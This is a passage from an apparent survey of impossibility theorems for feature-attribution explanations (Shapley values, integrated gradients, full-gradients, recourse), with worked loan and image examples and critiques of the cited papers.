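Completeness here is unrelated to efficiency, and monotonicity differs from the MIM condition of the same name. The other two axioms, *strong irreducibility* and *strong completeness*, allow the point y to be any possible input, not only one in the sample. Despite their names, they are weaker than irreducibility and completeness, because every point in the sample is also a possible input.

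A small example has two features:

| Point | f₁ | f₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the sample contains only x₁ and x₂, and we want to explain the label of x₁. The set {f₁ = 0} is not valid, because x₂ has the same value of f₁ but a different label. The sets {f₂ = 0} and {f₁ = 0, f₂ = 0} are both valid, but the second contains a superfluous value. If we add x₃, {f₂ = 0} is no longer valid, and only {f₁ = 0, f₂ = 0} remains. The labels follow the same pattern as the hall light with two switches, where the position of one switch isn't enough to determine whether the light is on.

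### Five conflicts, and a sixth

Amgoud and colleagues require feasibility and validity of every explainer. Given these two, they list five minimal sets of axioms that conflict, where dropping any one axiom from a set removes the conflict:

- **Success, irreducibility and monotonicity.** With two points in the sample, {f₂ = 0} is the only explanation of x₁ that the explainer may return. Monotonicity requires it to keep this explanation when x₃ arrives, but validity forbids that.
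- **Success, irreducibility and counter-monotonicity.** After x₃ arrives, the explainer has to return {f₁ = 0, f₂ = 0}. It could not return this pair before, so more data has added an explanation.
- **Strong irreducibility and strong completeness.** If a guarantor is always sufficient for a loan, so is a guarantor plus a phone number on file. Completeness requires the explainer to list the longer explanation, and irreducibility forbids it.
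- **Success, coherence and irreducibility.**
- **Coherence and completeness.**

The paper states that there are no other minimal conflicts, but its own example contains another, between **completeness and monotonicity**. With two points, completeness requires the explainer to return {f₂ = 0}. Monotonicity then requires the explainer to keep that explanation after x₃ is added, even though the explanation is no longer valid.

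The last two conflicts in the list both follow from a table with three rows. With loans in place of the original's abstract labels, it reads:

| Collateral | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Small loan |
| Yes | No | Large loan |
| No | No | No loan |

The only valid and irreducible explanation for the small loan is {guarantor = yes}, and for the large loan it is {collateral = yes}. An irreducible explainer must therefore return both explanations to satisfy success, and any explainer must return both to satisfy completeness. But an applicant with both a guarantor and collateral fits both explanations, which violates coherence.

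This can happen only because she is missing from the table. The bank would make one decision about her, and adding her row would invalidate at least one of the explanations. In general, if explanations of two different labels are compatible, some possible input fits both. When the sample contains every possible input, validity would give that input two labels, which is impossible, so validity guarantees coherence. When the sample is only part of the input space, that input may be missing, and both explanations can be valid. Longer explanations can prevent this. For instance, complete rows with different labels always differ in at least one value, so they are never compatible, but they usually contain values that are superfluous given the sample.

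### What each kind of explainer gives up

Amgoud and colleagues also find five maximal compatible sets, to which no other axiom on the list can be added. An explainer that satisfies each set shows what it costs:

| What the explainer returns | Axioms it gives up |
|---|---|
| Every explanation valid on the sample | Coherence, monotonicity, both forms of irreducibility |
| Every valid explanation without superfluous values, judged on the sample | Coherence, monotonicity, counter-monotonicity, both forms of completeness |
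| Every explanation valid for all possible inputs | Completeness, both forms of irreducibility |
| Every explanation valid for all possible inputs and without superfluous values, judged on those inputs | Irreducibility, both forms of completeness |
| Nothing | Success, both forms of completeness |

The third and fourth explainers look better than the first two, but they need the label of every possible input. Checking one explanation against all inputs is co-NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in general. Checking it against a sample takes time proportional to the number of rows times the number of features.

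Amgoud and colleagues would give up irreducibility and completeness for explainers that work from only a sample. They argue that people have a right to an explanation, which supports success, and that explanations should not be wrong, which supports coherence. They prove that an explainer can satisfy feasibility, success and coherence together, and describe two practical ways to build one.

They try both on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features and seven classes. On this sample, giving milk is sufficient for the antelope to be a mammal, and having feathers is sufficient for the crow to be a bird. No animal in the dataset has both, so the two explanations are incoherent. Their *irrefutable* explainer discards every explanation that is compatible with a valid explanation of another label. Its explanation for the antelope needs 14 of the 16 features, including hair, four legs, a tail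 and no venom.

The other explainer fits a decision tree that reproduces all 101 labels, then explains the tree. It explains the antelope by milk alone, and the crow by feathers and no milk. These explanations are much shorter, but they depend on the tree testing for milk first. A tree that tested for feathers first would fit the data just as well and explain the crow by feathers alone. As with the three-row loan table earlier, the data don't determine which model is right.

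Whether incoherence matters depends on whether the missing input, the one that fits both explanations, could exist. Applicants with both collateral and a guarantor surely exist, and the bank's explanations should not imply that they will get two different loans. But no animal both gives milk and has feathers, so that combination is a poor reason to add 12 or 13 features to an explanation. Amgoud and colleagues suggest resolving such conflicts with constraints on the possible inputs, which would keep the explanations short when only impossible inputs fit both.

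### Constant attributions for a changing output

Some axioms conflict even when we can query the model at every input. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) considers piecewise-linear models, such as networks with ReLU units. The inputs of such a model fall into regions, and within each region the output is w · x + b, where the weights w and the constant b are fixed.

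The axiom of *weak dependence* requires all inputs in a region to get the same attributions, which may depend only on that region's w and b. Gradients satisfy this axiom. The *completeness* axiom requires the attributions and the input to determine the output. A version with a baseline requires the input, the baseline and the attributions for both to determine the difference between the two outputs.

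Efficiency in the usual sense conflicts directly with weak dependence, because the attributions would have to stay constant within a region while their total, f(x) − f(x′), changes with x. Srinivas and Fleuret use a weaker form of completeness, which makes their result harder to prove. For example, the weights of a linear model with no constant term satisfy their version, because multiplying each weight by its feature's value and adding the products gives the output.

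With D features, the formula for a region has D weights and a constant, but there are only D attributions. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that two different formulas must have the same attributions. Calculating the output from these attributions would then give the same answer for both formulas at every input in the region, but two different linear formulas can't agree throughout a region. For instance, 2x and 2x + 5 have the same slope, so knowing the slope isn't enough to determine whether the output at x = 1 is 2 or 7.

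The counting step needs an assumption that Srinivas and Fleuret don't state, because one number can encode two. For example, alternating the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324, from which we can recover both. Attributions built this way would satisfy both axioms but be useless to a reader. Requiring attributions to vary continuously with w and b excludes them, because no continuous rule can compress D + 1 numbers into D without losing information.

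The conflict therefore also depends on the constants. It does not arise for ReLU networks without them. Nor does it arise in the version with a baseline if the baseline and the explained point lie in the same region, because the constant then cancels.

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a model that returns x₁ + 3x₂ if both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ if both are greater than 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives:

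| Explained point | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three points lie in the region where x₁ has three times the weight of x₂, so Srinivas and Fleuret find the first two rows counter-intuitive. But the integrated gradients correctly account for the whole rise from the baseline, and most of the path to (1.5, 1.5) runs through the region where x₂ has the larger weight. The slopes are also correct, but they measure only how the function changes near each point.

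Their escape is to give the network's constants attributions as well. For a ReLU network with constants b₁, b₂ and so on,

f(x) = Σ over features i of xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ over constants j of bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ.

These *full-gradients* satisfy both axioms. For the income score with a ceiling, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), an applicant with an income of 2 gets an attribution of 0 for income, and the constant outside the ReLU gets the entire score of 1. The method needs no baseline, but attributing her score to a constant in the network explains little to the applicant. The attribution also depends on how the network is written. If the same function is written as x − ReLU(x − 1), the constant inside the ReLU gets the entire score instead.

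For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the full-gradients into a single saliency map called FullGrad. In their tests, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed a classifier's output less than blacking out those ranked lowest by four other methods. They acknowledge that FullGrad can't satisfy both axioms either, because it gives only one number per pixel, so its good results must have another explanation.

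### Advice that changes direction

An applicant at (1.5, 1.5) who wants to raise her score slightly should start with x₁, even though x₂ has the larger integrated gradient. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) ask when attributions can serve as this kind of advice.

They assume that a person can change her input by at most a distance δ and wants a sufficient improvement, such as a rise of τ in the score. *Recourse sensitivity* requires the attributions to point towards an input y that achieves this, whenever one is within reach:

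φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0.

If no such input is within reach, any attributions are allowed. *Robustness* requires φ to be continuous, so that a tiny change in a person's features never makes the advice change abruptly.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem with a website that checks profile pictures for contrast. It takes the difference x, in suitable units, between the average brightness of the background and that of the person, and accepts the picture if the score x² is high enough. Suppose a user can change x by at most 1 and wants to raise the score by at least 0.5.

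- Darkening the background by 1 changes the score by (x − 1)² − x² = 1 − 2x, which is enough if x ≤ 0.25.
- Lightening it by 1 changes the score by 1 + 2x, which is enough if x ≥ −0.25.

The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25, where only darkening works, and positive above 0.25, where only lightening works. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where both changes work, but a zero attribution indicates neither change.

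SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at randomly shifted copies of the input, gives 2x for this score and so fails at x = 0. In an experiment with real images, SHAP, LIME, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all produced flat maps for one rejected image. Following any of these maps would have left the score unchanged.

The proof depends on users having a choice of directions. If they need a rise of 2 instead of 0.5, darkening works only for x ≤ −0.5 and lightening only for x ≥ 0.5. Nobody in between can reach the goal, so the attribution may pass through zero there, and the attribution 2x satisfies both axioms. The general theorem is that for any measure of improvement that depends only on the scores before and after the change, some continuous model makes the two axioms incompatible. The theorem excludes trivial cases, such as goals that nobody can reach, and requires an input space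 large enough to build the model.

Efficiency can prevent good advice even when robustness isn't required. Fokkema and colleagues consider f = e^(−x²), with a baseline of 0 and a user who wants to lower the output. As there is only one feature, every efficient rule must return f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. This number correctly measures how the output differs from the baseline's, but a user at a large positive x who read its sign as a direction would reduce x, which raises the output.

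Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should have priority over robustness. An explanation that gives the nearest acceptable input always satisfies recourse sensitivity, but its advice changes abruptly where two such inputs are equally near. Such ties are usually rare, though many people may be close to one. Two people with almost identical pictures could get opposite advice. This seems tolerable if both pieces of advice work, and it's certainly better than telling someone whose picture falls between theirs to change nothing.

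Restricting the models also helps. If the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the straight line between any two of them, the nearest accepted input is unique and varies continuously. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but the picture check does not, because it accepts both very dark and very light backgrounds. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest explaining such a model in terms of more abstract features. "Increase the contrast" would be good advice for every rejected picture, as long as users know how to do it.

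Their remaining suggestion is to return a set of directions instead of one. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) develops a similar idea. It proves robustness guarantees for an explainer that returns every input that achieves the goal and is almost as near to the original as the nearest such input. Returning the full set is impractical because it is infinite for continuous features and can grow exponentially with the number of discrete features. For the profile picture, however, two suggestions would be enough: darken the background or lighten it.

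## Do attributions that satisfy the axioms answer users' questions?

The applicant who scored 0.35 probably wants to know whether the bank would score her higher if she earned more, not how her shortfall divides among her features. People often take a positive attribution for income to mean that more income would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine when users can draw such conclusions.

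### Three banks

Suppose an applicant earns 5, in units of £10,000, and the baseline is an applicant with no income. Three banks use only income, and their scores follow straight lines between the values in the table:

| Bank | Income 0 | Income 4 | Income 5 | Income 6 | Attribution at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

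When income is the only feature, efficiency fixes its attribution at f(5) − f(0). Banks A and B therefore give income the same attribution, although a raise would help the applicant at A and hurt her at B. Banks A and C treat her and everyone with a similar income identically, yet their attributions have opposite signs. Adding other features doesn't change these results if the score is a sum of separate terms, because linearity and the dummy axiom then give income the same attribution as if it were the only feature.

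Fokkema and colleagues showed that continuous attributions must give bad advice to somebody. The problem here can affect any applicant.

### No better than a coin

Bilodeau and colleagues frame the user's task as choosing between two hypotheses about how a model's output behaves when one feature moves by at most δ and the others stay fixed. For example, one hypothesis may be that the output rises with income, as at bank A, and the other that it falls, as at bank B. The user sees the attributions of all the features and can apply any decision rule to them. *Specificity* is the probability that the user accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the same probability for the second. Each is measured on the model for which the rule does worst.

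Someone who ignores the attributions and flips a coin gets 1/2 for each. A biased coin favours one hypothesis over the other, but the two probabilities still add up to 1. The theorem is that, for any complete and linear attribution method and a rich enough class of models,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Banks A and B illustrate the proof. Their attributions are the same, so the user accepts "falls" with the same probability h for both. Her specificity is therefore at most 1 − h and her sensitivity at most h. The general proof starts from any two behaviours near the explained point and extends each with a straight line outside that neighbourhood. Changing a line's slope changes the model's output at the baseline and therefore its attribution, so the slopes can be chosen to give both models the same attribution.

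The construction works only if part of the baseline distribution lies outside the neighbourhood and the class of models contains the constructed functions, as the class of large ReLU networks does. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in earlier sections. It means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get in its own function. Baseline Shapley, marginal Shapley and integrated gradients satisfy this. Conditional Shapley does not, as the copied coin example showed, and Bilodeau and colleagues leave that method to future work.

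The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. The two axioms are compatible, since SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both, so Sarpong and Commey misread the paper when they cite it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem also doesn't cover all methods or all models. Bilodeau and colleagues write that a general impossibility result is unobtainable, because most methods identify a linear model correctly. And because the theorem is about the worst case, it rules out a guarantee but doesn't measure how often users would go wrong in practice.

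### Does the inference usually fail?

Some researchers do infer that a feature has no effect when its Shapley value is near zero. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, which used this inference to identify eligibility criteria that had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem doesn't apply to that study, because it needs features with more than a few possible values and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. But the inference is unsafe for yes-or-no features too. At the bank that approves applicants with exactly one of two loans, consider an applicant who has both. Relative to an applicant with neither, each loan gets a Shapley value of 0 because its effects with and without the other loan cancel, even though paying off either one would get her approved.

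Bilodeau and colleagues give a case where the inference fails on average. They use the models f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the point x = 1 with a baseline distribution for which the average of xⁿ lies between 1/2 and 1. They prove that the attribution and the slope then have opposite signs for at least a quarter of the models. The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that the average of x in the baseline distribution is zero. If n = 2 and the baseline is instead the single value 0.87, the signs disagree for only about 1% of the models, because the baseline is close to the explained point.

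They also argue that the plain slope is more reliable for small changes. This is true for any one model if the changes are small enough, but their proposition fixes the size of the change, δ, before the model is chosen. For any fixed δ, some network is flat at the applicant's income but rises steeply within δ above it, so the slope is zero although the output changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three were sets of small images. They trained ten networks on each and chose 20 test inputs. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. The two tasks were to predict whether raising the feature would give a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output would vary more than in 80% of comparable cases.

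SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The results are plotted as curves, without summary numbers.

I think the experiment on predicting a direction is harsher on the methods than the theorem requires. Bilodeau and colleagues predicted "raise" whenever the attribution exceeded a cut-off. But for a linear model with weight w, the attribution is w · (x − x′), which has the opposite sign to w whenever the feature is below its baseline value. If the baseline is the average, this happens in about half of cases, and the rule does little better than chance, even though the attribution and the two feature values determine w exactly. If the baseline is each feature's minimum, no feature is below it and all the signs are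 correct. This would explain why integrated gradients generally did better with the minimum as the baseline than with the average.

Dividing each attribution by the feature's distance from its baseline would remove this error, but by the theorem no correction works for every model. Bilodeau and colleagues chose their rule because other researchers use attributions this way, and it is a fair test of that practice.

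The image results are harder to interpret. The slope did not predict the effect of a 10% change in one pixel well, even though a network should be almost linear over such a small change. When Bilodeau and colleagues tried smaller changes, limited numerical precision sometimes left the output exactly the same. It may have affected the results for the larger changes too.

### Asking the model directly

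Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead stating the question precisely and then querying the model. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, one can evaluate the model at random points in the neighbourhood and see whether the output changes. This test is always right when the output is constant throughout the neighbourhood. It can miss a change that does exist, but the risk shrinks with every query, provided there is a limit on how fast the output can vary.

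They give an example in which a user wants to know whether raising ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, by up to 5% can change the output by 1%. They assume that moving all the features by at most some amount never changes the output by more than that amount, and calculate that about 20,000 random queries will detect a 1% change with a probability of over 90%.

This calculation does not account for the edges of the neighbourhood. If the output changes only when all ten features are near the top of their 5% range, reaching the same probability takes about 22 million random queries. A regular grid with three evenly spaced values per feature detects the change with certainty in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries, because some grid point always lies close enough to the largest change to reveal it.

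The number of queries still grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. But an applicant who asks about one feature at a time needs only three queries per feature, or 30 for all ten features.

### When attributions do reveal the slope

Attributions are a better guide to the effect of a change when the model is nearly linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a theorem about this for methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, which they call sensitivity. They write the model as its straight-line approximation at some point, plus a remainder. By linearity, the attributions split in the same way. The straight-line part has a separate term for each feature, and completeness and dummy leave only one possible attribution for it:

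φᵢ = (slope in feature i) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) + the attribution of the remainder.

If we take the slope at the explained point and use a baseline of zero, the first part is gradient × input. For d features between 0 and 1, the second part has length at most L·d·M/2, where M is the model's greatest curvature and L limits how much the attributions can change for a given change in the model's outputs. A linear model has no curvature, so its second part is zero.

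The bound is loose for other models. For f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions based on the slopes are (1, 1), while baseline Shapley gives (1/2, 1/2). Here L = 2 and M = 1, so the theorem allows a remainder of length 2, nearly three times the length of the Shapley attributions.

Integrated gradients has no finite L. For example, the output of f = 0.01 · sin(10,000 · (x₁ − x₂)) always lies between −0.01 and 0.01, but its integrated gradients at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), are 100 and −100. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the method, but its conclusion still holds, because limited curvature directly limits how much the slopes can vary along the path.

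Taimeskhanov and Garreau regard the resemblance to gradient × input as a weakness of the axioms, since that method can behave like an edge detector on images. Their alternative builds on the box functions mentioned earlier. Suppose a box contains everyone whose income lies between a and b and whose age lies between c and e. Income's attribution is e − c if the applicant's income is in the range, and 0 otherwise. The attribution uses the width of the age range because, if almost every age qualifies, income mostly determines whether an applicant is in the box.

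A sum of many small boxes can approximate any continuous model. With this choice, as the boxes shrink, the attribution for income approaches the average output over all ages with the applicant's income held fixed. Statisticians call this average *partial dependence*.

Partial dependence answers an easily stated question: what score does the model give, on average, to someone with this income? But it violates the dummy axiom. If a bank gives everyone a score of 0.6, every feature gets an attribution of 0.6, although subtracting the overall average would correct this. Partial dependence also can't distinguish banks A and B. Income is their only feature, so there is nothing to average over, and the attribution at both is the applicant's own score of 0.5.

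### Does the fault lie with additivity?

Kumar and colleagues think the additivity axiom suits additive models and little else. They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than Shapley's other axioms. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its value minus its average, which is what most people would expect. For a product of independent features with averages of zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever the features' values.

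For f = x₁·x₂ at (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature gets an attribution of 1/2. Raising x₁ by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the output, whereas raising x₂ by 0.1 adds 1. The equal split is defensible for someone who asks what would happen if a feature returned to its average of 0, because either change would remove the whole output, but it doesn't help someone choosing which feature to adjust slightly.

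Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, make a more general case against linearity. If every player's Shapley value in a game W is zero, adding W to any other game leaves that game's Shapley values unchanged. Such games form the *null space* of the Shapley value. With 20 players, a game has 1,048,576 values but only 20 attributions, so the null space has 1,048,556 dimensions.

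They study how well attributions rank the players. They add the players one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and sum the values of the sets this produces. They call this total the *inclusion AUC*. A good ranking has a high total because it reaches high values early. They prove that for three or more players, the possible orders fall into at least two groups, and that any game can be changed so that all the best orders lie in any chosen group while the Shapley values stay the same.

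For example, three features might independently add 3, 2 and 1 to the output. Adding them in that order and summing the outputs after each step gives 3 + 5 + 6 = 14, the highest total for any order. Lowering the output by 10 both for the first feature alone and for the other two together leaves the Shapley values at (3, 2, 1), because a change that affects a set and its complement equally never alters them. But the same order now gives −7 + 5 + 6 = 4, while the order second, first, third gives 2 + 5 + 6 = 13.

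Li and colleagues also found two four-player games for which the Shapley ranking is the best possible in each game but the worst of all 24 orders in their sum. A random search found this pair instantly, so such cases can't be very rare, though nothing suggests that they resemble real models.

Li and colleagues propose a family of rules that approximate the game with a simple sum. Each rule gives every player i a number xᵢ and sets a constant b so that b plus the numbers of the players in S is as close as possible to v(S) across all sets S. Minimizing the sum of squared errors gives the Banzhaf value, which is linear, but minimizing the maximum error gives a rule that is not. Li and colleagues show that their rules can give up linearity and efficiency while keeping symmetry, the dummy property and a form of monotonicity. They report that the rules did well compared with semivalues in ranking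 experiments, but claim only "potential effectiveness".

Giving up linearity doesn't remove the blind spot in the three-feature example. The rule that minimises the maximum error also returns (3, 2, 1) both before and after the change, so it recommends the same poor order. Giving up linearity doesn't help with the income example either. With one feature and one baseline, the game consists only of the scores at incomes of 0 and 5, which are the same at banks A and B. Converting the model to a game therefore discards the slope before any of the game's axioms apply.

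### A feature that made no difference to this decision

Users also ask which facts a decision is based on. Suppose a bank sends an application to a clerk if the applicant is a new customer and exactly one of three documents is missing. A computer handles all other applications. A new customer has supplied all three documents, so no clerk sees her application.

Her documents alone guarantee this outcome, because with nothing missing it makes no difference whether she is a new customer. The three documents form the only set of features that guarantees the outcome and contains nothing superfluous. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature *irrelevant* for a prediction if it belongs to no such set, so customer status is irrelevant here. They use the same function, with abstract yes-or-no features, to argue that Shapley values mislead. If all combinations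 of features are equally likely, the values are:

| Feature | Shapley value | Needed to guarantee the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| New customer | 0.172 | No |
| Each of the three documents | −0.120 | Yes |

The irrelevant feature therefore has the largest absolute value. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because customer status does matter for applicants with one missing document. The positive sign also makes sense, since a clerk sees 3/8 of new customers' applications but only 3/16 of all applications. Marques-Silva and Huang reject any defence based on the sign, because customer status neither secures the outcome nor offers a way to change it. I think they are right if the user wants to know what the decision depended on, but 0.172 is a reasonable answer if she wants to know why the output differs from the average.

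They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature scores higher than a relevant one for at least one input. But each function has 16 inputs, and the problem occurs in only about 10% of all function-input pairs. An irrelevant feature scores highest, as in the example, in 1.9% of the functions and 0.16% of the pairs. Most real models have many more features, so these percentages may not apply to them.

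The argument began in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which also describes cases in which relevant features have a Shapley value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the misranking result to yes-or-no functions with any number of features. Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that the whole concept of Shapley values for explanation was "fundamentally flawed".

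*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that only the value function is at fault. In the example, v(S) is the average output when the features in S are fixed. *The Explanation Game* (2025) instead bases v(S) on whether fixing those features is sufficient for the prediction. If v(S) is 1 when they are sufficient and 0 otherwise, only sets containing all three documents have a value of 1, so each document gets 1/3 and customer status gets 0.

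This repair works in general. Adding an irrelevant feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so the feature is a dummy in the new game and gets zero. Adding a relevant feature does so at least once, and adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the relevant feature's value is positive. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires value functions to yield scores that are zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. It also requires them to work for predictions that aren't numbers, such as "small loan" or "large loan", which can't be meaningfully averaged.

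Unlike the old scores, the new ones are never negative and always add up to 1, so they don't show how much or in which direction a feature moved the output. They can also hide large differences in importance. For example, suppose f = 100x₁ + x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1, and the user wants to explain the exact output at (1, 1). Both features are necessary to guarantee an output of 101, so each gets 1/2. One could count outputs close to 101 as the same prediction, but the user would have to choose how close. Like the explainers of Amgoud and colleagues that cover all possible inputs, the new scores can take very long to compute.

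### What people take the numbers to mean

Kumar and colleagues doubt that Shapley values match the way people explain things. They cite Miller's finding that people usually explain why one thing happened *rather than another*. SHAP explains why an applicant got her score rather than the average score, which may be a score that no applicant can get, such as 0.5 when the model returns only 0 or 1.

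People also prefer some causes to others. In an example that Kumar and colleagues take from Miller, a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. People tend to name the temperature as the cause, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference incompatible with dividing the credit, but Shapley values do match it in some cases. With "wrong temperature and no mutations" as the baseline, the values for a beetle with both mutations are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. For a beetle with only one mutation, the temperature and that mutation get 1/2 each, so the values no longer favor the temperature.

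Kumar and colleagues also show that someone who already has the highest possible score can get a positive attribution. A score of 2 − (x − 1)² averages 0 if x follows a standard normal distribution, so a person with x = 1 gets an attribution of 2. If she raises x because the attribution is positive, her score will fall.

Professionals also misread attributions. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, who observed and surveyed data scientists using interpretability tools, including SHAP. Many of them misunderstood what the SHAP output represented but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. In a company that Passi and Jackson studied in 2018, managers judged a model useful because some of its most important features matched their intuitions about the business. When other features looked wrong, a data scientist explained that models use "a lot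 of complex math" to reveal things people may not know. No list of features could have counted against the model if managers treated the expected ones as support and accepted this explanation for the rest.

Weerts and colleagues (2019) tested whether SHAP explanations helped people judge if a prediction was correct, and found no evidence that they did.
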